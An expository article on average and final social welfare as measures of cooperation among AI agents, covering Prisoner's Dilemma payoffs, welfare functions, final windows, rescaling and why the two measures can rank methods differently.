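# Average and Final Social Welfare as Measures of Cooperation Among AI Agents

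## Welfare, cooperation and time in groups of AI agents

Social welfare measures how well a group did as a whole. Researchers who study groups of AI agents borrowed the term from economists, who apply it to societies. They let several agents act in one environment, record what each agent earns, and in the simplest case add up the earnings. The agents may be programs that learn by trial and error, or large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Evaluators who do this over many periods get a welfare figure for each period, and usually want to reduce these to a single figure to compare methods. Average welfare is the mean across all periods, and final welfare is the value at the end.

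Average and final social welfare can favour different groups. Suppose two pairs of agents play the same game for five rounds. One pair earns a combined 3 points in every round. The other earns a combined 2 points in each of the first three rounds and 4 in each of the last two. The steady pair earned more in total, 15 points against 14, but the improving pair was earning more by the end. One more round at the same rates would have brought both totals to 18. Which pair cooperated better depends on what the points stand for and what counts as cooperating.

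### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Researchers mostly study cooperation in social dilemmas, situations in which each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect (act for their own gain). Each agent then receives a score, called a payoff, that depends on both choices. Each cell below lists the first agent's payoff, then the second agent's.

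| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second agent cooperates, the first gets 2 points by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the second agent defects, the first gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives the first agent one more point either way, and the same is true for the second. So two agents that each follow their own interest get 1 point each instead of 2, and the sum of their payoffs falls from 4 to 2.

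Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, give a general test for two-player games of this kind. Each player receives $R$ for mutual cooperation and $P$ for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector receives $T$ and the cooperator receives $S$. The game is a social dilemma if $R > P$, $R > S$ and $2R > T + S$, and if at least one of two temptations exists: $T > R$, which they label greed, or $P > S$, which they label fear. The table above has $R = 2$, $P = 1$, $T = 3$ and $S = 0$, so it meets the test, with both greed and fear present. The condition $2R > T + S$ excludes games in which a pair would do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating. Here, taking turns would earn the pair 3 points a round, compared with 4 for mutual cooperation.

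If the two pairs were playing this game, a total of 3 means that one agent cooperated and the other defected, so the steady pair had exactly one cooperator in every round. By the same table, both agents in the improving pair defected for three rounds and then cooperated for two. The steady pair therefore made five cooperative moves and the improving pair made four. Their overall totals, 15 and 14, also differ by one because each extra cooperator adds exactly one point to the sum.

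The sum of payoffs is evidence of cooperation, but the strength of that evidence depends on the game. If the temptation payoff is 3.9, for example, the game still satisfies all the inequalities, but an exploiter and its victim together earn 3.9 points, almost as much as two agents that cooperate fully.

### Why researchers use welfare at all

A team has a natural score when all its agents receive the same reward, and Du and colleagues report that all the team methods they reviewed use the shared reward or the win rate. Choosing a score is harder when each agent has its own payoff. Payoffs of 3 and 0 have a higher sum than payoffs of 1 and 1, but the agent that gets 0 would prefer the second outcome, and the rules of the game don't determine how much its loss should count. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*,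 concluded that no single number can adequately track a system with mixed incentives. They reported four measures: efficiency (the group's total reward per time step), equality, sustainability (how late in an episode the rewards arrive, on average) and peace (how many agents are free to act at a given moment).

Researchers still add up the payoffs, and they have decent reasons. Payoffs are always recorded, while games more complex than the Prisoner's Dilemma often have no "cooperate" move to count. In Commons Harvest, a common test environment that grew out of the game in the 2017 study, agents walk around a map and collect apples. Apples regrow faster when other apples remain nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers within the episode. Whether picking an apple counts as cooperation or defection depends on how many are left and what the other agents are doing.

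In social dilemmas, welfare is also tied to cooperation by definition. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) define a social dilemma for games that unfold over many steps by three conditions: the group's total is higher when an agent cooperates than when that agent defects, each agent may be better off defecting, and all agents prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The first condition means that an agent raises the total by switching from defection to cooperation if the others don't change. Willis and colleagues also infer cooperation from welfare, because cooperation in such games comes in degrees that are hard to observe. They count a group as fully cooperative when it earns as much as agents trained to maximise the group's total.

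A group can earn more because its members cooperate, but also because they have become more skilful or because the environment happened to offer more rewards. Welfare is therefore most reliable as a measure of cooperation when comparing groups of similar ability in the same environment.

The wider field also links cooperation to social welfare. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes problems of cooperation as cases in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in this area, defines cooperative capabilities as those that increase social welfare in a wide range of environments. Neither definition specifies how to combine the agents' payoffs. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) defines welfare as any function that turns the agents' individual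 payoffs into one number, and gives a weighted sum as a common choice. The weights are usually equal, although some benchmarks, such as *GT-HarmBench* (2026), also use functions that reward an even split.

### Average and final welfare

A run is one complete execution of a group of agents in an environment, from start to stop. It consists of $T$ periods, and $T$ is the horizon of the run. If agent $i$ earns the payoff $r_{i,t}$ in period $t$, then per-period welfare is the sum over all $n$ agents:

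$$W_t = \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_{i,t}.$$

The sequence $W_1, W_2, \ldots, W_T$ is the welfare trajectory. Average welfare is its mean over all periods, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} W_t$. Final welfare is $W_T$, the value in the last period. Where a single period would be too noisy, final welfare is instead the mean over a stated number of last periods, called a final window.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Average welfare | Final welfare |
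|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady pair | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Improving pair | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2.8 | 4 |

The steady pair ranks higher on average welfare but lower on final welfare, a rank reversal. Both rankings are correct. Average welfare measures how much the group produced per round, including the bad start, and is what matters if the five rounds were the whole job. Final welfare measures the level the group had reached by the end, which matters more if the agents will continue working.

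Both measures are based on the sum of the agents' payoffs, so they don't show how those payoffs are divided. If the same agent defected in all five rounds, the steady pair's 15 points split into 15 and 0. If the two agents took turns defecting, they split into 9 and 6. Welfare is 3 in every round in both cases, so steady exploitation and turn-taking get the same score however the rounds are averaged.

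### Rounds, episodes and generations

The definitions leave open what a period is, and studies of AI agents count time in at least three ways.

The simplest unit of time is the round of play. Nobody retrains or replaces the agents during the run, though they may respond to earlier rounds. The five-round example above counts time this way, and so would an experiment in which the same LLMs play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. Averaging over the rounds gives the group's typical output. Because the models stay the same, a rise or fall between the first round and the last comes from the agents' reactions to one another and from changes in the environment.

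For learning agents, the natural unit of time is the training episode, which is one play-through of the environment before it resets. The agents adjust their behaviour from one episode to the next. In a 2017 study by Perolat and colleagues, the agents started out moving at random, and the group did well because random movement left plenty of apples to regrow. From about episode 900, the agents had become so good at harvesting that they stripped the map, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples per episode as at the start. After about episode 1,500 the total began to climb again, and it eventually rose slightly above its original level. Average welfare over the whole of training includes the collapse, while final welfare leaves it out and so makes the group look successful.

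The high final welfare came in large part from agents removing one another from play, which few people would describe as cooperation. Agents in that game could fire a beam that removed another agent for 25 steps, and they used it steadily more as welfare recovered. With fewer agents harvesting at any one time, the apples had time to grow back. When Perolat and colleagues ran the experiment with the beam disabled, the agents learned much less sustainable behaviour. The removals were visible only in the separate measure of peace.

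Training time can also be measured in both episodes and the time steps within them. The efficiency measure in the 2017 study divides the group's total reward by the length of the episode, so each point on the training curve is an average over steps, and the curve runs over episodes. Later studies usually report the end of that curve. Willis and colleagues train for 9,000 episodes of 2,000 steps at each stage of their procedure and compare the collective reward at the end of training. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) averages each agent's return over the final 20,000 environment steps in two of its three environments, then sums the results across agents. At 2,000 steps per episode, that window would hold ten episodes. The "average return" in such a study may therefore be an average over the steps within each episode, but taken only from episodes at the end of training.

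The third unit is the generation. The evaluator follows a population made up of several types of agent, and types that earn more take a larger share of the next generation. Welfare can therefore change even if no individual agent learns. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark that compares rules and institutions meant to sustain cooperation among LLMs, includes a test of this kind. In the baseline without these mechanisms, current models in most cases defected 100% of the time. As the population adapted, selection drove out the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o, and everyone's payoffs fell. An average over generations would be higher than the final population's welfare because it would include earlier periods, when models that have since disappeared were still contributing.

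Final welfare describes the last stretch of play when the agents are fixed. When the agents learn, it describes the behaviour that training has produced, and when a population adapts, it describes the mix of agents that has survived.

### The missing standard

Evaluators have no accepted measure of cooperation. In 2023 Du and colleagues reviewed the measures used in mixed-motive settings, where the agents' interests partly align and partly conflict. They found that researchers agreed on the importance of the collective return, meaning the total reward of all agents over an episode (some papers divide it by the number of agents), but had little consensus on how to measure cooperativeness. A few papers shared measures of sustainability and equality. Others counted how much waste the agents cleared from a river, how often they gave each other gifts, or what proportion of the coins they picked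 up were of their own colour. Such counts can be informative within one environment, but cleared waste cannot be measured in a game without a river. The review called for a new set of measures that would apply generally.

Later work gives little sign that the field has found one. In a January 2026 survey, Hao and colleagues still describe research on groups of LLM agents as fragmented and without a unifying theory. Another survey, *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (2025), lists evaluation frameworks designed for language models as future work. Surveys this broad are fairly weak evidence about metrics, and the measures experimenters use are better evidence. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of environments for learning agents, has a separate measure for each environment, on the grounds that the return alone cannot fully capture behaviour. These measures include the number of apples left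 on the map, the number of river tiles cleaned, and the number of blue mushrooms eaten, which benefit only agents other than the eater. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) returned to the four measures from 2017.

Some researchers have proposed better measures. Wantlin and Adams (2026), in *Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning*, complain that researchers often judge cooperativeness on an "I'll-know-it-when-I-see-it" basis, and propose a formal measure that defines cooperation by comparing what happened with what could have happened. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues for measuring traits of individual agents, such as whether they keep commitments even when doing so leaves them worse off. It argues that cooperative behaviour in a toy dilemma is weak evidence about real deployments, because it may reflect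 the wording of the prompt or an agent too incompetent to exploit anyone. That objection applies to welfare figures from toy games as much as to counts of cooperative moves.

Collective return is therefore still the most widely shared measure, but papers differ in the periods over which they measure it. "Average welfare" and "final welfare" are descriptive labels, and there seems to be no standard pair of metrics with those names. In one paper, the final value covers a set number of environment steps, while in another it covers the end of training, however that paper defines it. A welfare figure is hard to interpret, and harder to compare with other figures, unless the evaluator states the period, the horizon and the final window.

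## Computing average and final welfare

After choosing the period and the horizon, an evaluator must turn a table of payoffs into a number. The default is to add up the payoffs, but the evaluator must also decide which agents to count, whether to measure income or wealth, how long to make the final window and whether to rescale the result. Several of these choices can change which method ranks highest.

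### Combining the agents

The sum of payoffs is also known as utilitarian welfare. Its two best-known rivals depend on how evenly the agents share the total. Egalitarian welfare is the payoff of the worst-off agent, $\min_i r_i$. Nash welfare, which derives from John Nash's work on bargaining, is the geometric mean of the payoffs:

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} r_i\right)^{1/n}.$$

For two agents, this is the square root of the product.

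| Payoffs of two agents | Sum | Minimum | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 and 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The even split ranks last of the three outcomes by the sum, but first by both the minimum and Nash welfare. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) place Nash welfare between the extremes of the sum and the minimum. Nash welfare rises when a transfer of payoff from a better-off agent to a worse-off one narrows the gap between them, whereas the sum stays the same. Unlike the minimum, it also rises whenever one agent gains and none loses, provided all payoffs are above zero.

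The choice of welfare function can also change how real methods rank. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) simulated an economy in which AI agents gather materials, trade, build houses and pay income tax. The tax policies they compared included the Saez tax, a formula from economic theory, and a schedule modelled on US federal income tax. The Saez tax always did better when welfare was a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, with more weight on poorer agents. When welfare was total wealth multiplied by a measure of equality, the US schedule often did better, especially with ten agents.

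Nash welfare requires payoffs of zero or more. Researchers whose environments have negative payoffs can first add a constant to every payoff, but this can change the ranking. In the table, 4 and 4 has a higher Nash welfare than 9 and 1. Adding 5 to every payoff turns these pairs into 9 and 9, with a Nash welfare of 9, and 14 and 6, with a Nash welfare of about 9.2, so the uneven pair now ranks higher. Multiplying all of one agent's payoffs by ten doesn't change the ranking, because every method's Nash welfare grows by the same factor. An added constant is easier to defend if it has a meaning. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025), for example, measures Nash welfare against a benchmark allocation in which all users are worst off.

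Some researchers skip the root and use the plain product, which is how *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) defines Nash welfare. This doesn't affect the ranking for a single set of payoffs, but it can when welfare is averaged over time. Suppose one pair earns 6 each in both of two periods, and another earns 1 each and then 9 each. The average product is 36 for the first pair and 41 for the second, while the average geometric mean is 6 for the first and 5 for the second.

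### Agents first or time first

Average welfare combines numbers across agents and across periods, and the evaluator can do either first. Write $F$ for the welfare function and $\bar r_i$ for agent $i$'s mean payoff over the run. Combining the agents first gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} F(r_{1,t}, \ldots, r_{n,t}),$$

and combining the periods first gives

$$F(\bar r_1, \ldots, \bar r_n).$$

With the sum, both orders give the same answer. With Nash welfare, the answers can differ widely. If two agents alternate, so that one earns 10 and the other 0 and then the reverse, Nash welfare is 0 in every period, so its average is 0. But each agent earns 5 per period on average, and the Nash welfare of 5 and 5 is 5. The minimum also gives 0 in one order and 5 in the other. For both functions, combining the periods first never gives the lower score.

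*Remembering to Be Fair* (2023) calls the agents-first order "timepoint-first" and lists the mean and the last value, which are average and final welfare, among the ways to combine the resulting series. It also points out a weakness of this order, which is that welfare scores taken period by period don't reflect whether an agent's loss at one time was made up by a gain at another. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) mentions scoring a run instead by its worst stage or by a rolling window that drops the distant past, and treats the choice of method as an open problem.

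The problem of turn-taking is especially clear in Escape Room, one of the games in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*. At each step, each of five agents pulls a lever, goes to the door or stays put. An agent loses 1 point for pulling. If at least three agents pull at the same time, the door opens and every agent at the door earns 10 points. The highest possible total per episode is 17, with two agents earning 10 each and three losing 1 each. The sum, minimum and Nash welfare of such an episode are the same whichever three agents pull, so no score computed separately for each episode can show whether the agents take turns pulling or the same three always pull.

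The researchers therefore averaged each agent's return over many episodes before combining these averages across agents. They also tested a ledger, in which each agent keeps a running estimate of what everyone has earned in past episodes and discounts its own gains if it has been ahead.

| Escape Room, five agents | Total return | Nash welfare (after adding a constant) | Worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|
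| Same agents always pull | 17.00 | 6.96 | −1.00 |
| With the ledger | 13.08 | 7.50 | +1.27 |

The ledger group is worse on the sum and better on the other two measures. If the agents had rotated perfectly, the total would have stayed at 17 and Nash welfare would have been 8.4 by the study's formula. They did worse than this because they didn't coordinate. Each pulled the lever on the first step with a probability of about 0.35, more or less independently of the others, so exactly three pulled only 18% of the time. The averages show that the agents shared the burden in the long run, but not that they took orderly turns.

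High Nash welfare doesn't prove cooperation either. In the study's version of Commons Harvest, the apple-picking game, a control that used no information about the other agents had the highest Nash welfare of any learner. Learners trained to improve the others' average outcome and given the others' true rewards collected more than twice as many apples in total (657 compared with 302), but one agent took about 560 of them.

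Fan and colleagues argue against averaging rewards over episodes before computing welfare. They consider a policy that gives two users rewards of 1 and 0 in half of the episodes and 0 and 1 in the other half. Each user gets 0.5 on average, so the Nash welfare of the averages is 0.5, even though the Nash welfare of every episode is 0. They prefer a policy that reliably gives both users slightly less than 0.5. So they add up each user's rewards within an episode, compute welfare for that episode, and then average the welfare over episodes.

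I think the two orders differ in whether they let a later gain make up for an earlier loss. In Escape Room, the same five agents meet in every episode, so it makes sense to let their gains and losses balance out. Fan and colleagues' order is better if each episode serves different people or if one bad episode does lasting harm.

### Agents that drop out

Suppose five agents start a run, three drop out, and the remaining two earn 10 points each. The sum is 20, and the mean is 10 per survivor but 4 per original member. The gap is wider for minimum and Nash welfare, which are both 10 among the survivors but 0 if the missing agents count as earning nothing.

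Dividing by the number of survivors can make a group appear to improve when it has only shrunk. Suppose five agents each earn 4 points per round in the first half of a run, and the two survivors each earn 10 in the second half. The group produces 20 points per round throughout. Average welfare is 7 and final welfare is 10 per survivor, but both are 4 per original member. A method could raise its score per survivor by getting rid of its poorest agents, so the original membership is the safer denominator for comparing methods. Using it means counting a missing agent as 0, which is a convention, and a bad one where payoffs can be negative, because an agent would then raise the group's score by dropping out instead of taking a loss.

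Another option is to report survival separately. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, placed six LLM agents in a small grid world for 40 turns and gave them different sets of written rules. Every ten turns, an overseer removed the agent that had contributed least to the teams' building projects, so at most two could survive. The score for a run was

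$$\max(0,\; 0.5P + 0.3V - 0.2C),$$

where $P$ is the share of the projects completed, $V$ is the share of the original agents alive at the end and $C$ is the frequency of aggressive acts.

Agents with rules to sabotage their opponents and hoard resources completed 26% of the projects, close to the 30% completed by agents with rules to be helpful, harmless and honest. But none of the saboteurs survived, compared with a third of the helpful agents, and the saboteurs' overall score was 0, compared with 0.249 for the helpful agents. The endpoint is also ambiguous because the overseer removes an agent at turn 40, so final welfare per survivor depends on whether the evaluator counts survivors before or after that removal.

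### Income and wealth

The payoffs so far have been flows, amounts that agents earn in a period. Some environments record a stock instead, such as the coins an agent holds or the fish left in a lake. The change in a stock $S$ over a period is a flow, and adding up the changes over a whole run gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(S_t - S_{t-1}) = S_T - S_0,$$

because all the values in between cancel. If a group's wealth goes from 0 to 3, 5, 9 and then 10, the changes are 3, 2, 4 and 1, which add up to 10.

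If agents keep what they earn, final wealth is starting wealth plus total income. It therefore ranks groups exactly as average income does when all groups start with the same wealth and play for the same number of periods. For example, two groups that start with nothing and earn 10 points over four periods both have a final wealth of 10 and an average income of 2.5 per period, even if one earns everything in the first period and the other in the last.

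| | Earns early | Earns late |
|---|---|---|
| Average income | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Final income | 0 | 10 |
| Average wealth | 10 | 2.5 |
| Final wealth | 10 | 10 |

The late earner has higher final income and the early earner has higher average wealth, while their average income and final wealth are equal. "Average" and "final" are therefore ambiguous until the evaluator specifies what the series records, such as income or wealth. When computed from the agents' own earnings, neither measure includes what the agents leave behind, so a group can raise its final income by catching the last fish.

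The tax experiments are a good example of a final score that is really cumulative. In the first version of that work, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, trained an AI planner to set tax rates, with the objective

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^t(\mathrm{swf}_t - \mathrm{swf}_{t-1}) + \mathrm{swf}_0.$$

Here $\mathrm{swf}_t$ is social welfare at step $t$, $H$ is the length of an episode, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that gives later changes less weight if it is below 1. The planner's reward at each step is the change in welfare. With no discounting, $\gamma = 1$, the changes cancel as above and the objective becomes $\mathrm{swf}_H$, welfare at the end of the episode. (The 2021 version used a discount factor of 0.998 over 1,000 steps, so there the objective only approximates final welfare.)

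The planner's undiscounted objective is formally final welfare, since its formula contains only the last value of welfare in an episode. It still reflects the whole episode, because welfare depends on the coins each agent holds, and an agent's coins at the end are the sum of its after-tax incomes over all ten tax periods. A coin earned in the first period therefore counts as much as one earned in the tenth.

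Final welfare also adds up each agent's income over time before combining the agents. One of the welfare functions multiplies total wealth by an equality index that runs from 0, when one agent owns everything, to 1, when all own the same amount. Suppose one of two agents earns 10 coins in the first year and nothing in the second, and the other does the reverse. Final wealth is 10 each, so equality is 1 and welfare is 20. If the evaluator applied the same function to each year's income, equality and welfare would both be 0 in each year.

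### The length of the final window

If the noise in per-period welfare is independent across periods and has standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean of the last $k$ periods has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$. If $\sigma = 2$, for example, the standard error is 2 when $k = 1$ and 0.5 when $k = 16$.

A longer window also includes older periods. If welfare rises steadily by $b$ per period, the mean of the last $k$ periods is on average $b(k-1)/2$ below the underlying level in the last one. If $b$ is 0.05, a sixteen-period mean is too low by $0.05 \times 15/2 = 0.375$ on average. The typical error is the square root of the sum of the squares of this shortfall and the mean's random error.

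| Window | Standard error | Lag | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 4 periods | 1.00 | 0.075 | 1.00 |
| 16 periods | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.63 |
| 64 periods | 0.25 | 1.575 | 1.59 |

With these numbers, the best window is about 15 periods. It gets shorter as the trend gets steeper, and longer as the noise increases. In practice the noise is rarely independent across periods, because agents react to what has just happened. If half of each period's deviation carries over into the next, the standard error of a 16-period average is about 0.83 instead of 0.5.

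Window lengths vary widely between papers. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2012), in *Comparative Evaluation of Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, had learning algorithms play repeated games and averaged each agent's payoff over the last 20% of play. The 20,000-step window in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* covers 0.4% of training, or twenty episodes. A window set as a percentage grows with the run, so 20% is 20 periods out of 100 but 2,000 out of 10,000. A fixed window always averages the same number of periods, which make up a smaller share of longer runs.

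I think the wide window in the 2012 study is easier to defend than it sounds, because a long window does little harm once behaviour has stopped changing, and Albrecht and Ramamoorthy checked for this. They counted an agent as converged if its action probabilities stayed within 5 percentage points of their values at the start of the window. In games where the players disagreed about the best outcome, between 87% and almost 100% of plays met this criterion, depending on the algorithm.

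A window may also not cover a whole number of cycles. For the two agents that alternate between 10 and 0, a final window of one period gives a Nash welfare of 0 whether the evaluator averages over time or combines the agents first. If the evaluator averages over time first, a three-period window gives the agents averages of 6.67 and 3.33 and a Nash welfare of 4.71, and only windows with an even number of periods give 5.

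Training runs differ from one another whichever window the evaluator chooses. In Clean Up, where agents must clean a river so that apples can grow, self-interested learners collected an average of 248 apples in the final window, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 198 across eight training runs. Averaging over more of each run would do little to narrow that interval, so the evaluator needs more runs.

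### Rescaling between games

Points in one game aren't worth the same as points in another. A common-sense remedy is to place welfare on a scale from 0, where everyone defects, to 1, where everyone cooperates:

$$\frac{W - W_{\text{defect}}}{W_{\text{cooperate}} - W_{\text{defect}}}.$$

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, two defectors earn 2 together and two cooperators earn 4. Rescaling sets these totals to 0 and 1, so the steady pair's average welfare of 3 becomes 0.5 and the improving pair's 2.8 becomes 0.4. Rescaling can't change a ranking within one game, because it subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same positive number.

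Rescaling can change which method ranks higher when scores are averaged across games. Suppose the Prisoner's Dilemma runs from 2 points for full defection to 4 for full cooperation, and a second game runs from 20 to 100. Method A earns 4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 60 in the second game, while method B earns 2 and 80. B has the higher mean on raw points, 41 compared with 32. After rescaling, A scores 1 and 0.5 and B scores 0 and 0.75, so A has the higher mean, 0.75 compared with 0.375. The second game decides the raw comparison because its point differences are larger. Rescaling gives each game's full range equal weight, which may be a poor choice if the second game matters more. It also magnifies noise in games where cooperation makes little difference. If full cooperation is worth only 0.5 points more than full defection, a standard error of 0.5 points is as large as the entire rescaled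 range.

A rescaled score also doesn't measure the share of agents that cooperated. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a temptation payoff of 3.9, a pair in which one agent exploits the other scores 0.95, even though only one of the two cooperated.

In some games, full cooperation should not be the upper end of the scale because it doesn't produce the highest total reward. If all five agents in Escape Room pull the lever, each loses a point and nobody is at the door to leave. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* instead divides by the best possible total, which works because agents that all stay put earn 0. This makes groups of different sizes comparable. One type of learner earned about 31 of a possible 45 points with ten agents and about 5.5 of 8 with three, which is 69% both times.

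Albrecht and Ramamoorthy counted how often a group came within 5% of each game's best possible welfare. In the games where players disagreed about the best outcome, Nash Q-learning had the second-highest average welfare of the five algorithms they tested but the lowest share of near-optimal plays, 69.5%. The highest and lowest average welfare differed by only about 1%. The researchers based the count on each agent's average strategy, not on the payoffs, so it can't distinguish two agents that switch together between two good outcomes from two that choose independently at random and often fail to coordinate. Both pairs have the same average strategies.

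## Why the two measures can rank methods differently

In the five-round example, the steady pair was ahead for three rounds and the improving pair for two. Average and final welfare can rank two methods in opposite orders only if each method is ahead at some point. An evaluator can therefore often rule out a reversal by plotting the two welfare trajectories together, and can sometimes calculate how long a run must be before both measures favour the same method.

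### When the two measures must agree

Suppose that method A's per-period welfare is never below method B's. Write $D_t = W_t^A - W_t^B$ for A's lead in period $t$. A's lead in final welfare is $D_T$, and its lead in average welfare is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_t.$$

If no $D_t$ is negative, neither measure can rank B above A. This also holds when final welfare is averaged over any final window, because the mean of non-negative numbers is non-negative. The two measures can therefore rank the methods in opposite orders only if the trajectories cross, with A ahead in at least one period and B ahead in at least one other.

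The two methods' welfare curves must cross for the measures to rank them differently, but crossing does not guarantee it. If B is ahead in the last period, A has the higher average only if its total lead from earlier periods is larger than B's lead in the last one. The steady pair was 2 points ahead in total after four rounds and lost 1 point of that lead in the fifth, so it kept the higher average.

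The rule assumes that the evaluator combines the agents' payoffs in each period and then averages over time. If the evaluator instead averages each agent's payoffs over time first, the two measures can rank methods differently under Nash welfare even when the methods' welfare curves never cross. The two agents that alternate between 10 and 0 have a Nash welfare of 0 in every period, but each averages 5 over time, so their average welfare is 5. Two agents that each earn 1 point in every period have a Nash welfare of 1 throughout, which puts them ahead in every period but gives them the lower average welfare.

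### Rising trajectories can still cross

Average and final welfare can rank methods differently even when trajectories are monotone, meaning that they never change direction. In *Metric Aggregation Divergence*, Zhang, Nie and Zhao (2026) study computer searches for good policies in which one stage of the software summarises a trajectory differently from the next. This mismatch changed the winning policy in 83% of 300 runs of one simulation. Zhang, Nie and Zhao say that all standard summaries give the same ranking when trajectories are monotone, but a small example shows that this isn't true in general.

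| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Average welfare | Final welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late riser | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Early riser | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |

Neither trajectory ever falls, yet the late riser has higher final welfare but lower average welfare. If its first three values were 0, 1 and 2, it would rise in every period, but its average would increase only to 3.25.

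Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to the range of parameters they studied, and their nearly monotone simulation produced few reversals. That could happen if the methods' trajectories have similar shapes. Trajectories that are the same positive curve multiplied by different constants, for example, never cross. The lack of crossing prevents a reversal, even if the trajectories go up and down. A method that earns 5, 9, 5 and 9 beats one that earns 4, 8, 4 and 8 on both measures.

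### The disagreement interval

When two trajectories cross, the horizon determines whether the measures disagree. Suppose that method A earns 6 points in every period, while method B's agents start at 0 and learn. B's welfare at time $t$ is

$$10\left(1 - e^{-t/20}\right),$$

which climbs quickly at first and then levels off towards 10. The calculation is simpler if time is continuous.

B's final welfare passes A's when $10(1 - e^{-t/20}) = 6$. This gives $e^{-t/20} = 0.4$, so $t = 20\ln 2.5$, or about 18.3.

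B's average welfare over a run of length $T$ is

$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T 10\left(1 - e^{-t/20}\right)dt = 10\left(1 - \frac{20}{T}\left(1 - e^{-T/20}\right)\right).$$

Setting this equal to 6 and solving numerically gives a $T$ of about 44.6. For every horizon between about 18 and 45, final welfare therefore favours B and average welfare favours A. (With whole periods, starting at $t = 1$, the measures disagree for horizons from 19 to 43.)

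| Horizon | A, both measures | B, average welfare | B, final welfare | Higher average | Higher final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 2.13 | 3.93 | A | A |
| 30 | 6 | 4.82 | 7.77 | A | B |
| 60 | 6 | 6.83 | 9.50 | B | B |
| 100 | 6 | 8.01 | 9.93 | B | B |

The interval is so long because B has to make up for its slow start. When its per-period welfare reaches 6, B is about 47 points behind in total. Its per-period lead is tiny at first and can never exceed 4 points, so B needs another 26 periods to catch up.

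The interval is longer if B learns more slowly or if A's earnings are closer to B's ceiling. Replacing 20 with 40 in the exponent halves B's learning speed and doubles both ends of the interval, to about 37 and 89. If B learns at the original speed but A earns 9 points instead of 6, the measures disagree from about 46 to 200, because B's eventual advantage is only 1 point per period.

A wider final window shortens the interval. If final welfare is the mean over the last ten periods, B takes the lead on it at about 23.5 instead of 18.3, because the window includes older, lower values. B still takes the lead on average welfare at about 45.

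### Exploration can make trajectories cross

Learning agents often have to try actions that may turn out badly. This lowers welfare early in a run and can raise it later, so a method that explores a lot may well start with lower welfare than one that explores little and end with higher welfare.

Theorists have studied this trade-off for a single learner in the multi-armed bandit problem, in which the learner repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown average payouts. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) compares two kinds of loss. Cumulative regret is the total payoff the learner gives up during the run by not always playing the best machine. Simple regret is the difference in average payout between the best machine and the one the learner recommends at the end. The paper proves that the smaller the upper bound on cumulative regret, the larger the lower bound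 on simple regret, whatever rule the learner uses to choose its recommendation.

The two goals require different amounts of exploration. To reduce simple regret at the fastest rate, the learner must keep playing every machine in proportion to the length of the run. To keep cumulative regret low, it should play inferior machines a number of times that grows only with the logarithm of that length. The theorem doesn't apply directly to groups of agents, because slot machines don't react to the learner, and simple regret measures the quality of a recommendation instead of the last period's payoff. Still, it's a good reason not to expect one method to be best on both measures.

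Crossing curves also make it harder to select ordinary learning algorithms. *LCDB 1.1* (2025) is a database of learning curves, which show how an algorithm's error changes as it gets more training data. The researchers tested successive halving, a procedure that compares algorithms on a little data, drops the weaker ones and gives the others more. When the curves in a group rarely crossed, the procedure almost always chose the best or second-best algorithm. It did so less often when the curves crossed frequently, although starting with more data reduced the difference.

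### Final welfare as an estimate of the long-run average

If a method's welfare settles at some level, its average welfare tends to the same level as the run gets longer. For any small margin of error, there is a number of periods $N$ after which welfare stays within that margin of the settled level. The first $N$ periods contribute a fixed total to the sum, so their effect on the average shrinks to zero as the run length $T$ grows.

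Final welfare can therefore estimate the long-run average, often much more accurately than the average so far. Method B's long-run average is 10. After 100 periods, its final welfare is 9.93, while its average welfare is only 8.01 because it still includes the slow start. The average would take nearly 3,000 periods to get as close to 10 as final welfare is after 100.

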